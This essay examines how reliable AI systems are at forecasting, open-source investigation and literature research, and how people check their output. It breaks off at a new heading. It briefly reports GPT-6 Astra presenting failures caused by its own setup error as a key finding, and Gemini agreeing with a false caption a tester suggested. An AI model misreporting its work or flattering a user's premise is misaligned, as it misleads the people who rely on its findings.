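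Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. However, the human forecasts it used date from 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the bots by a large margin, which was true until 2025 but not in 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, has changed his position. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville has worked with one of the companies that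 build such bots.

### Where a record can come from

AI accuracy is well documented for hurricanes and forecasting tournaments because the questions are frequent, the answers arrive soon, and someone outside the AI company publishes every score. In one season, Metaculus asked roughly 300 questions and had the answers within months. The Tow Center used only ten photos, and Full Fact published the errors but not the number of questions.

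Another advantage of forecasting questions is that the answer doesn't exist yet, so no model can have seen it in training or found it on a web page. Photo tests become less reliable once the photos are published, and Bellingcat had to drop five of its 25 after printing them in an article. Anyone continuing such a test must keep adding new photos whose origin they know for certain.

Even good forecasters have no such record on many of the questions that matter most. Alexander gives the example of whether a stock market crash becomes more likely if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, nobody can score the forecast. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Alexander also reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress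 every year. Among other examples, Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

Questions about causes are harder still. If the Democrats win and the economy then shrinks, the recession may have been coming anyway and may have helped them win. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute's researchers are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

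## How open-source investigators use AI

A chatbot that gets most questions about a photo's origin wrong can still supply a useful clue, and open-source investigators have a method for turning clues into findings. In *open-source investigation*, or OSINT, investigators draw their findings from publicly available material and show how they reached them, so that others can repeat the work. OHCHR counts material as open source if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. A satellite image or a public post qualifies, but a witness's message to an investigator doesn't. People investigate this way partly because they often can't visit the scene. A government may refuse them entry, or a court may open its investigation long after the event.

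### The method before AI

The Berkeley Protocol divides the work into six phases, which the blog post *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Preservation sensibly comes before verification, because an online post can disappear while someone is still checking it.

Three Bellingcat researchers give more practical advice in *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. They advise investigators to link to the original post so that readers don't have to trust whoever shared it. The first upload may also contain metadata, such as the camera's timestamp, that later copies lose. Investigators should save the post in an outside web archive, such as the Wayback Machine, and leave footage unaltered. The sound on a video of the shooting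 of the Colombian journalist Abelardo Liz helped Bellingcat work out where the gunfire came from, a clue that would have been lost if someone had put music over it. Investigators should also publish their steps and whatever they couldn't establish.

Investigators usually split a claim into parts, typically the place, the date, the people involved and the event itself, and look for separate evidence for each. The guide gives an example of what can happen when people skip this step. In December 2023, baseball fans were waiting to learn which team Shohei Ohtani would join when a private plane left Anaheim, California, where he had been playing, for Toronto. Some decided that Ohtani was on board and about to sign for the Toronto Blue Jays. The flight data supported the route and the date, but nobody had evidence of who was on the plane, and the passenger turned out to be a Canadian businessman.

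Investigators work out the place and date with checks like those on the flood photo. To establish the date, which they call *chronolocation*, they also look at shop fronts and advertisements.

### One investigation with AI

Suppose an investigator takes up the neighbour's flood photo. AI could help at five stages, and each stage needs its own check:

1. An image search finds the oldest copy on a Romanian Telegram channel, and an AI translates the caption as "last winter's flood". Somebody who reads Romanian confirms the words that give the date.
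2. The AI reads the blurred pharmacy sign. The investigator looks for a pharmacy of that name in a business directory.
3. The AI suggests three towns that have such a pharmacy near a bridge. The investigator compares each with street-level images, and only one has the church tower in the right place.
4. The investigator now wants to know who first moved the flood to the neighbour's area, and has the AI write a program that collects public posts containing the photo. They first run it on a channel where they have already counted the posts by hand.
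5. The program collects 4,000 posts, and the AI picks out 60 with the false caption. The investigator opens all 60 and reads a random sample of the others.

Opening the 60 posts reveals any that the AI included by mistake, but not the ones it missed. If the investigator reads 150 of the other 3,940 and finds none with the false caption, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of those 3,940 have it. That could still be nearly 80 posts, and the first false caption might be in one of them. To find out who posted it first, it would be better to read every post older than the earliest of the 60.

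Many investigators now have AI write programs for them. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, published a guide to *vibecoding*, in which a person describes a tool and an AI writes the code. None of the five people interviewed for it is a software engineer. Omer Benjakob, a reporter at the newspaper Haaretz, has built more than a dozen tools that stay on his laptop. Eitan Livne, who had collected texts in Arabic dialects for 20 years, loaded them into a vibecoding app and within days had a tool that identifies a text's dialect. A tool like this needs more checking than one that only collects posts, because each answer is a verdict. Someone has to test it on texts whose dialect they already know to find out how far to trust it.

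Robinson, Heisler and Stummvoll (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify* that AI can also pull names, phone numbers and email addresses out of thousands of pages. They quote Jess Ben Arosh, an OSINT analyst in Toronto who asked Gemini's research tool for a report on Jess Ben Arosh. The tool found two useful leads, the analyst's OSINT work and an old page from an acting career, but wrongly concluded that they belonged to two people in Toronto with the same name.

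### An investigation of an AI encyclopedia

A case from 2026 shows how AI can help with a much larger job. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its language model, Grok, writes the articles and accepts or rejects changes suggested by readers. In August 2026, Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Ronald Robertson of Stanford reported that the whole process had stopped in April without any announcement (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). DiResta describes the use of AI in the podcast *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026).

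The investigation began with suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks, although Grokipedia had once decided on most suggestions within minutes. To test whether the model was avoiding sensitive topics, the researchers suggested adding to the page on SpaceX, another Musk company, that it had gone public in June. Nobody disputes this, but their suggestion also got stuck, as had the same suggestion from other users.

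Another possibility was that Grokipedia still updated its most popular pages. DiResta used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to download edit records from pages likely to be popular. Robertson took a more systematic sample using the site's search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages with a given word in the title. He entered the 10,000 most common title words and got a list of over 300,000 pages. In their sample, 34,519 pages had a total of 225,496 suggested edits. Grokipedia had accepted or rejected none of them in the past three months, and 13,002 were still pending.

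The model might also have kept rewriting articles without processing the queue. To check, DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine had saved before and after 24 April, and found no change to the text of any article. If even 1% of pages had changed, a random sample of 480 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. The Wayback Machine doesn't save pages at random, but there is no obvious reason it would save unchanged pages more often.

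The edit log was also unreliable. The Tow Center had kept a copy of edits up to January for a study that CJR published on how Grok was increasingly editing its own encyclopedia. DiResta had Claude look up the same edits on the live site. Many that Grokipedia had once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had removed the passages they concerned. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, this happened to nine of ten edits, even though the article seems to include them. Even an accurate AI summary of the live log would therefore have misreported which edits had been accepted.

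DiResta also wanted evidence from other people, partly because Musk sues critics. Users on Reddit and X had complained about stuck suggestions, and one wrote in mid-June that the queue had been stuck for more than 50 days, which also points to late April. Staff at the Wayback Machine saw the same pattern in their records. After publication, Grok wrote on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April. DiResta told Klonick and colleagues that Grok may have taken this from the article, in which case its reply added no evidence.

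The researchers couldn't establish why the edits had stopped. Silverman (2026) reports in *Briefing* that the site was accepting edits again by early October. His co-author, Alexios Mantzarlis, looked up ten countries whose leadership had changed since April and found that eight of the Grokipedia pages listed the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

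### False captions and timestamps

Claude mainly fetched records in that investigation. Asking an AI what a picture shows is riskier, as tests by WITNESS demonstrate. WITNESS helps people document human rights abuses on video, and three of its staff describe the tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*.

When testers showed Gemini a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv and asked a neutral question, it identified the photo correctly. They then said they had read that the photo was from the Los Angeles fires and asked Gemini to confirm this. Gemini agreed that it appeared to be a recognisable photo of a recent major incident in Los Angeles. A user who reads a neighbour's caption and asks, "Is this the flood in the next town?" could be misled in the same way.

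In another test, WITNESS started with a photo of the ruins of a shopping mall in Kut, Iraq, that burned down in July 2025. The testers used an AI image editor to restore the building and added a security-camera timestamp of 15 October 2025, 10:45 AM. When they asked when the photo was taken, Gemini replied that the shadows and street activity fitted the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only after they asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. An investigator who had split the claim into parts would probably have asked that question anyway, and could then have confirmed the fire from news reports.

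Chatbots also assigned real locations to fabricated scenes. ChatGPT suggested the Erez and Kerem Shalom border crossings as locations for an AI-generated video labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border". ChatGPT and Gemini both treated an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine and pointed to landmarks such as the Coca-Cola billboard.

In another test, WITNESS altered a news photo of rescuers after the 2024 floods in Spain. The testers added an Arabic street sign, put some people in military clothing and removed the name of the Spanish police force from a jacket. Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after the earthquake of September 2023. ChatGPT was more cautious, but it offered to search for reports of floods in Arabic-speaking countries, which would have led the user away from Spain.

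These tests show that such mistakes can happen, even in a confident answer that gets the landmarks right. The tests don't measure how often they happen, since the Reuters Institute article doesn't give the number of trials and WITNESS made several of the pictures specifically to mislead. Results also changed over time. On 11 October 2025, none of the models questioned a picture labelled "10 October 2025, Gaza", despite reports of a ceasefire on that date, but later tests produced more accurate answers.

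Tal Hagin, an OSINT expert quoted in the article, distinguishes between using language models to "replace" human reasoning and to "augment" it. For fact-checking, Hagin recommends treating them as an "advanced search machine" rather than a source of proof. That is good advice as long as the model actually runs the search. WITNESS asked Gemini to find other copies of an AI-generated video of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shoplifting. Gemini found none and gave an irrelevant answer instead of reporting that.

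### The Tajirish video

A successful geolocation is weaker evidence that footage is genuine than investigators have long assumed. For example, on 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state media circulated a recording of a security-camera screen that appeared to show an Israeli strike on a street in Tajirish, in northern Tehran.

Fact-checkers and forensics experts declared the video genuine. Some had matched the buildings and compared the scene with other verified footage, and one worked out the exact coordinates of two strikes. But the AI detection experts WITNESS contacted found signs of possible manipulation. There were blurred patches where somebody might have painted over part of the picture, and the explosion seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally.

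Nobody disputes that the strikes happened. Geolocation shows that the video depicts a real street, and other footage shows that bombs hit it, but neither rules out that someone altered this recording. The signs of manipulation are also inconclusive. Filming a screen might have caused some of the blurring, and according to the Reuters Institute article, AI detection tools often do badly on compressed or low-quality footage. An investigator could reasonably report that the strike is confirmed but the video's authenticity is unresolved.

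The dispute matters a great deal if the video is the only source for a further claim, such as how many people were in the street, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether there was a strike. WITNESS names Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison as another case of fabricated footage of a real event, one that major newsrooms had accepted.

A genuine image can also support a false claim. DiResta tells Klonick and colleagues about a screenshot of the Associated Press's vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. It seemed to show that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of about 24,000 newly counted votes. The screenshot was real, but the page updated his total almost immediately afterwards. When people on X asked Grok whether it was true, Grok answered "yes", and a picture of that answer went viral as proof of cheating. Grok changed its answer only after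 news organisations published corrections.

### Whether others can repeat the work

WITNESS argues that AI undermines the rule that anyone with the same public information should be able to verify a finding. As Magnus also noted, a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and with changes to the model, and users can't inspect how it reached them. This is a strong objection to relying on a verdict. If the only evidence for a location is that Gemini identified it, readers can only repeat the question, and they may get a different answer.

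The objection is much weaker for leads. Suppose an investigator uses Gemini to get a lead, Kyiv, and then matches the damaged building with street-level images. Readers can repeat the comparison even if Gemini's output is now "Los Angeles". Investigators also had unrepeatable leads before AI. Chris St. Germain, who hosts an OSINT podcast, told Robinson and colleagues that the work takes "a little bit of luck".

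Findings that something doesn't exist are harder to repeat. The strength of a claim like "We found no older copy of this photo" depends on how thorough the search was, and readers can't judge that without a record of the search. An investigator who relies on AI for such a search should therefore save the questions, the date, the model's name and the pages it returned, including the ones that seemed useless.

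DiResta and Robertson's main finding was also negative, since they reported finding no decisions after April. Readers can assess it because the article explains how the researchers chose the pages and how many they examined. The article doesn't mention Claude, which makes no difference to someone who looks up a few edits on the site. But if a program skipped some records, the researchers could have missed decisions, and readers would need the code to check for that.

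A saved program is easier to repeat than a conversation because it normally does the same thing each time it runs on the same data, whereas a chatbot that reads the same pages twice may not. But the original data may no longer be available. Grokipedia relabelled old decisions, closed its public feed of edits and later resumed editing, so nobody could fully repeat the August study on the live site, with or without AI. The researchers noticed the relabelling only because the Tow Center had kept a copy, so Bellingcat's advice on archiving still matters when an AI collects the data.

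### What courts ask for

Courts are stricter about evidence than most readers. Mehandru and Koenig describe increasing demands for a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has possessed an item and for how long. Investigators can't always tell in advance whether they will need one. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source material in its findings, and its reports later supported the Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. OHCHR cites this as an example of information collected for one purpose and later used for another.

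Courts also typically rely on human investigators to testify about how they collected and analysed the material. An investigator can explain to a judge how they compared a bridge with a satellite image, and a lawyer for the other side can challenge the comparison. If the investigator relied on a chatbot to identify the location, they can only report its answer. The Reuters Institute article says AI assistance is likely to make an investigator's methods harder to defend, and may raise the already high standard for admitting videos and images. It also warns that companies may store or expose what users upload, so an investigator who uploads confidential footage to a chatbot could put a witness at risk.

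Using AI only for leads avoids much of this, because the investigator can testify about how they checked the leads. But a defence lawyer could still ask whether the AI passed over posts that pointed to a different culprit, and an investigator without a record of the search would have no good answer.

### Skill and volume

Some practitioners worry that regular use of AI will make investigators worse at thinking critically about results. David Taxer, an OSINT researcher, told Robinson and colleagues that the deeper challenge is "over-trusting AI", and that investigators must verify every result. Lange worries about fading skills, and somebody who no longer works out times from shadows can't tell whether Gemini's reading of the shadows in Kut made sense. *Trust but Verify* reports the worry but doesn't measure any loss of skill.

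The argument for using AI is that there is too much material for people to handle alone, and that AI-generated pictures and fake profiles keep adding to it. People also can't reliably spot the fakes themselves. Ben Arosh often asks audiences which of a series of photos and voice clips are real, and they are shocked to find they guessed wrong.

Hardly anyone could look through 225,496 suggested edits by hand, so the amount of material is a good reason to let AI collect and sort it. It is a weaker reason to accept an AI's conclusions, because sorting usually leaves few enough items that a person can check the ones they plan to publish. Speed is also a poor reason to skip the checks. The Bellingcat researchers in GIJN's guide put validation ahead of speed, and cite the amateurs who accused innocent people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the Bondi Junction stabbings in Sydney, based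 only on a similar name or face.

Some of the necessary knowledge is local. Anyone who lived in Kut would have known that the mall had burned down. WITNESS recommends that people who know the place, its politics and its language lead investigations. It also notes that AI models tend to be less reliable in the Global South, where they have less data to draw on.

A team could protect its skills by locating every tenth photo by hand before anyone looks at the AI's suggestion. This would take time, but it would also give the team a record of how often the AI is right on the kind of photo the team investigates.

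## How people use AI research assistants and whether they check the sources

An investigator who lets an AI sort 4,000 posts risks missing relevant ones that it leaves out, and scientists face the same risk with papers. A *systematic review* tries to find every study on a question, judge how good each one is, and combine the results. The people who write these reviews record each decision, so researchers can compare an AI's decisions with theirs at every stage. Most users of AI research assistants keep no such records, and the evidence about their habits comes from chat logs, browsing data and surveys.

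### The decisions a research assistant makes

Suppose a council officer asks a research assistant whether flood warnings by text message reduce injuries. The assistant will typically do the following:

1. Turn the question into search queries. If it searches for "text message" but not "cell broadcast", it may never find some of the studies.
2. Retrieve papers from the databases it can reach.
3. Screen the papers, usually by title and abstract, and drop those that look irrelevant.
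4. Extract details from the rest, such as the number of households and the size of the effect.
5. Summarise the results.
6. Attach citations to the sentences of the summary.

Each time the AI drops a paper during a search, it reaches another small verdict that the officer never sees. An ordinary database search also leaves papers out, but the officer would have chosen the search words and could scroll through the results.

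Polk Research Intelligence's *AI Found the Sources. Did It Find the Literature?*, a guide from a university library in Wisconsin, recommends checking three things: whether each source exists and supports the claim, how the system interpreted the question and what it left out, and whether the papers as a whole are adequate for the purpose. A quick background search, for example, doesn't need the coverage of a thesis.

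### Two missed papers among 1,700

Suppose a search returns 2,000 papers, 40 of them relevant. The assistant passes 300 on to the user, including 38 of the 40 relevant ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of relevant papers it keeps, is 95%. The other two relevant papers are among the 1,700 it excluded.

A careful user might read 200 of the 1,700 excluded papers, chosen at random. The chance that this sample contains neither missed paper is 1500/1700 × 1499/1699, or about 78%, so the user has only a 22% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 1,320 papers, and the assistant would have saved them little work.

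If the sample of 200 contains nothing relevant, the user can be 95% confident only that the assistant missed fewer than 24 relevant papers. If it found 38 and missed 23, its sensitivity was 62%.

Papers that the user already knows to be relevant make a more efficient test. If the pile contains ten of these, an assistant with a sensitivity of 62% would keep all ten less than 1% of the time, so the test can expose a bad assistant. But an assistant with a sensitivity of 90% would keep all ten about 35% of the time, so passing the test doesn't show that an assistant misses almost nothing. The papers a user already knows are probably also the easiest to find.

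If the 40 studies are of similar size and quality, missing two will barely change the average result. But if one of the two is the only large trial, or the only one that reports a serious harm, the review could reach the wrong conclusion.

People miss papers as well. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. That would be about five of the 40 relevant papers, so the assistant in this example does better than a lone human screener. They suggest using AI as a second reviewer when a team would otherwise have only one. If the team keeps every paper that either the person or the AI selects, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.65%, of the relevant papers. If both miss the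 same papers because the abstracts are badly written, the gain will be smaller.

### Errors at each stage

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared generative AI with people on the tasks in a systematic review. In the table, "risk of bias" means how likely it is that flaws in a study's design distorted its result.

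| Task | Number of studies | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Designing searches | 3 | Missed 68% to 96% of the relevant papers |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 7 | Wrong about 8% to 71% of papers (median 34%) |
| Screening full texts | 1 | Wrong about 4% to 46% of papers |
| Screening titles, abstracts and full texts | 2 | Wrong about 1% to 21% of papers |
| Extracting data | 5 | Wrong about 4% to 31% of items (median 14%) |
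| Judging risk of bias | 3 | Wrong in 10% to 56% of judgements (median 27%) |

The AI systems designed searches quickly but poorly. In the one study that measured time, they took 5 to 57 minutes, compared with 644 minutes for people. They extracted publication years, countries and numbers of participants well, but did less well with outcomes and descriptions of treatments. They misjudged the risk of bias in 10% to 15% of cases for randomised trials and in 40% to 56% for observational studies, where the risk is harder to judge.

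The screening figures combine relevant papers the AI dropped with irrelevant papers it kept, so they don't show how many relevant papers it missed. In the example above, the assistant dropped two relevant papers and kept 262 irrelevant ones, for an error rate of 13%. A program that excluded all 2,000 papers would have an error rate of only 2%, but its sensitivity, the share of relevant papers it kept, would be zero. Anyone choosing a screening tool should therefore ask for its sensitivity.

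Clark and colleagues judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias. Researchers often knew the right answers beforehand, and some adjusted their instructions until the AI did well, which would make it look better than it is. But most of the studies used published human reviews as the answer key, so an AI would get no credit for finding a paper that the human reviewers had missed. Human reviewers also make mistakes. The text of Clark and colleagues' review lists 3,071 records before screening and 2,971 exclusions, which should leave 100 records, but it gives 131.

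The review covers studies published up to January 2025, so none tested a model from 2026. Software built for systematic reviews has also done much better than the chatbots in these studies. In published tests, such software kept 82% to 97% of relevant papers when screening, and its searches found nearly 80%. A sensitivity of 95% is therefore realistic for a good tool, but not guaranteed.

AI can also find relevant papers that other methods miss, as AI-assisted searches did in a 2025 study by van de Schoot and colleagues cited by Polk Research Intelligence. Polk also cites a 2026 comparison by Chandler and colleagues, in which AI search tools returned papers from a wider range of countries than traditional databases did. Both kinds of search favoured highly cited papers and prominent journals, so a user who combines them may still miss obscure work.

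### Where the links lead

A citation can fail because the link is dead, leads to the wrong page, or leads to a page that doesn't support the claim. Readers notice a dead link as soon as they click it, but when a link opens a page on a real newspaper's site, they have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center ran in February 2025 and published in March. The researchers gave each tool extracts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose extracts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

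The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, used hedging language in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more queries right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

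These figures are a baseline for early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current models. The researchers also ran each query only once. Most importantly, the test asked chatbots to trace passages, so it doesn't show how often the pages a chatbot cites support its own claims.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a later test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which comes closer to this. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. The two tests measured different things, so although this result looks better than the Tow Center's, it doesn't show how much the tools had improved.

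### Choosing the main finding

A summary may give the most space to the wrong finding even if every sentence in it is true and every citation is good. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests for this as part of an attempt to automate its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards Epoch sets for its employees. A model that meets all of them scores 100%, which would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

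*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In one of its mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read the write-up without opening the results, where the missing answers were visible, would have learned something false about those models.

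Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. It would therefore be unwise to ask an assistant whether its own summary or a colleague's is better.

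Some research tasks can already be handed to AI. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. People can judge a chart at a glance, but they need to know the underlying material to judge whether a summary has the right main finding.

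### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, which doctors and health services use to decide what works. In November 2025, it issued a joint position on AI with three similar organisations, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The position allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and they remain responsible for the result.

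Flemyng and colleagues, who wrote the position statement, ask authors to decide on AI when they write the protocol, the plan that they draw up before starting the review. Evaluations by the tool's developer may not be enough, because they may cover a different subject or only papers in English. A team that is unsure may have to test the tool on part of its own review first. Authors should report:

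- the tool's name and version, and when they used it
- what they used it for
- the evidence that it is sound and suits this review
- any interest they have in the tool, financial or otherwise, and who funds it
- its limitations and how these might affect the review

Authors should also publish their prompts, the AI's outputs, and their data and code where practical. The reporting rules cover AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether to include a study or how far to trust the evidence. A team therefore has to disclose the AI even if a person approved each of its suggestions. That seems right, given the experiments in which people followed an AI's wrong ratings. Authors generally don't have to report AI that only improved their spelling or grammar.

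The statement sets no minimum sensitivity. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, calls the target accuracy for such work "an area of uncertainty" and surveyed people in the field to help set benchmarks. More detailed guidance followed in March 2026. It sorts uses of AI, by review task and type of tool, into acceptable use, use that requires human verification, and inappropriate use (Knowledgespeak, *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*). According to Cochrane, where a use is acceptable, reviewers may put the AI's output directly into their work if they acknowledge and account for its limitations.

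Cochrane is also testing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its own review teams. It chose the tools from 48 submissions and planned to have final results by the end of 2026.

### What logs show about checking

Outside systematic reviews, nobody requires users to check anything. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three researchers work with or for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

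This doesn't mean they checked a third of the answers. A scientist who asks ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph has followed up without checking anything, and one who asks "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same system. If a scientist checks properly by closing the chat and opening the cited paper, these logs don't record it.

Scientists in the logs also used ChatGPT for leads, often asking it to suggest what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. An evaluation is closer to a verdict than a lead is, though a scientist can still treat it as one more objection to consider.

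The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of this difference may be due to the questions, since Google doesn't show summaries for every kind of search. Many of the questions were probably also too trivial to be worth checking.

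People can do some of their checking before they click, by using the AI to sift sources, as Caulfield recommends. Before AI summaries, people often clicked on a search result, saw it wasn't the kind of page they wanted, and left within seconds. Someone who sifts well will make fewer of these visits, so fewer clicks doesn't necessarily mean less checking.

A fall in clicks could reflect better choices of sources as well as less checking. But better choices can't explain a click rate of 1%, because people still have to open a good source to see what it contains. On most visits to pages with a summary, people opened neither a cited page nor any other result.

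### Asking AI about personal matters

Some questions, such as whether a particular person should leave their job, have no source to check, so researchers can't measure reliance by counting wrong answers. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead sorted personal questions into four tasks and divided each task by whether the user asked for a verdict, which they call using AI as an "oracle", or for help reaching their own.

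| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help | Share asking for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Is she annoyed with me?" | "What else could her message mean?" | Over 90% |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was I selfish to say no?" | "How might other people see this?" | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I take the job?" | "What should I consider?" | 44% to 45% |
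| Writing to someone | "Write her an apology." | "Make my apology shorter." | 52% to 56% |

The shares come from two public collections of chats, one from 2023 and 2024 and the other from 2026. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the questions, and its labels matched those of human experts a little over 70% of the time. Only 18% of the prompts in the older collection and 38% in the newer one fell into any of the four tasks. The 18% overstates their share of ordinary use, because the researchers had filtered out most factual questions and creative writing.

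People who publish their chats may not be typical, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that analyses a person's chat history and shares only the labels. Fifty-two people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters contributed labels for 140,834 messages, dating from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of messages that asked for a verdict rose steadily over that time (the correlation with time was 0.80), though the correlation doesn't show how large the rise was.

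Before seeing their results, the participants ranked how often they used AI in each of the eight ways. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use; random guessing would have produced six or seven. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked AI to make a decision, which was the most common use in the logs but came fourth in their own ranking. They also tended to overestimate how often they asked it to set out different perspectives, which they ranked second but which came second to last in the logs.

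Two thirds of the participants expressed surprise at their results. When they compared their use with their ideal, 23 thought they used AI too much, 25 thought the amount was about right and four wanted to use it more. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and they may well have been right, but most were relying on an AI's assessment of how often they ask AI for verdicts. They had seen only charts and a few of their own prompts as examples.

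These logs record what people asked but not what they did with the replies. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" may be disappointed by the answer and realise they wanted the other job. Cheng and colleagues point out that people have long used coin flips this way. They worry that a chatbot's specific, confident answers leave less room for this kind of reflection than a coin or an ambiguous oracle does. That is plausible, but showing it would require tracking people's decisions as well as their prompts.

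### What journalists report about themselves

*AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists* reports a May 2026 survey by BECID, a Baltic centre that works against disinformation. The journalists used AI mainly to analyse documents, transcribe interviews, translate, edit and do background research. They verified material with other tools, most consistently reverse image search. They described AI as an assistant, not a replacement for their judgement, and several used it only to analyse documents they had uploaded or to get context.

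This is a good description of using AI as an instrument, and it matches what the open-source investigators recommend. But it shows what the journalists believe or want to report about their work, and nobody compared their answers with what they did. The participants in the oracle study also believed they mostly used AI to help them think, until they saw their logs. Journalists may know their own habits better, because checking is part of their job and editors ask about it. BECID doesn't state how many journalists took part.

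"Background research" and "summarising" are also broad terms. A journalist might have an AI summarise 3,000 leaked documents and then read only the twenty it picks out. They may describe this as analysis, not judgement, even though they relied on the AI to judge which documents were worth reading.

### Whether citations lead to checking

A citation lets the reader check a claim, but it may also make the reader feel that checking is unnecessary. Ding and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) by showing people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations and recording who opened them. People trusted answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

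People who checked may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the experiment doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. The effect of random citations is clearer, because people who see the links without opening them can't be responding to what the linked pages contain. A well-known name may have a similar effect. CJR cites a BBC report finding that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

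But people do check sources when it is easy and they have a reason to. In the experiment that put two passages of evidence behind buttons, 64% of participants always opened both, though judging the claims was the task they had agreed to do. Someone who follows a link from an ordinary AI answer may find a paywall, an error page or a long article they have to search for the relevant sentence. This difference in effort probably explains much of the gap between 64% and Pew's 1%, though the two figures come from very different situations.

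Citations can protect readers who never open them, as long as someone else does. When a newspaper misquotes a report, one reader who checks the report can get a correction published for everyone. A chatbot usually writes its answer for a single person, so nobody will open the link if that person doesn't.

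## Proposals for evaluating and overseeing each kind of reliance

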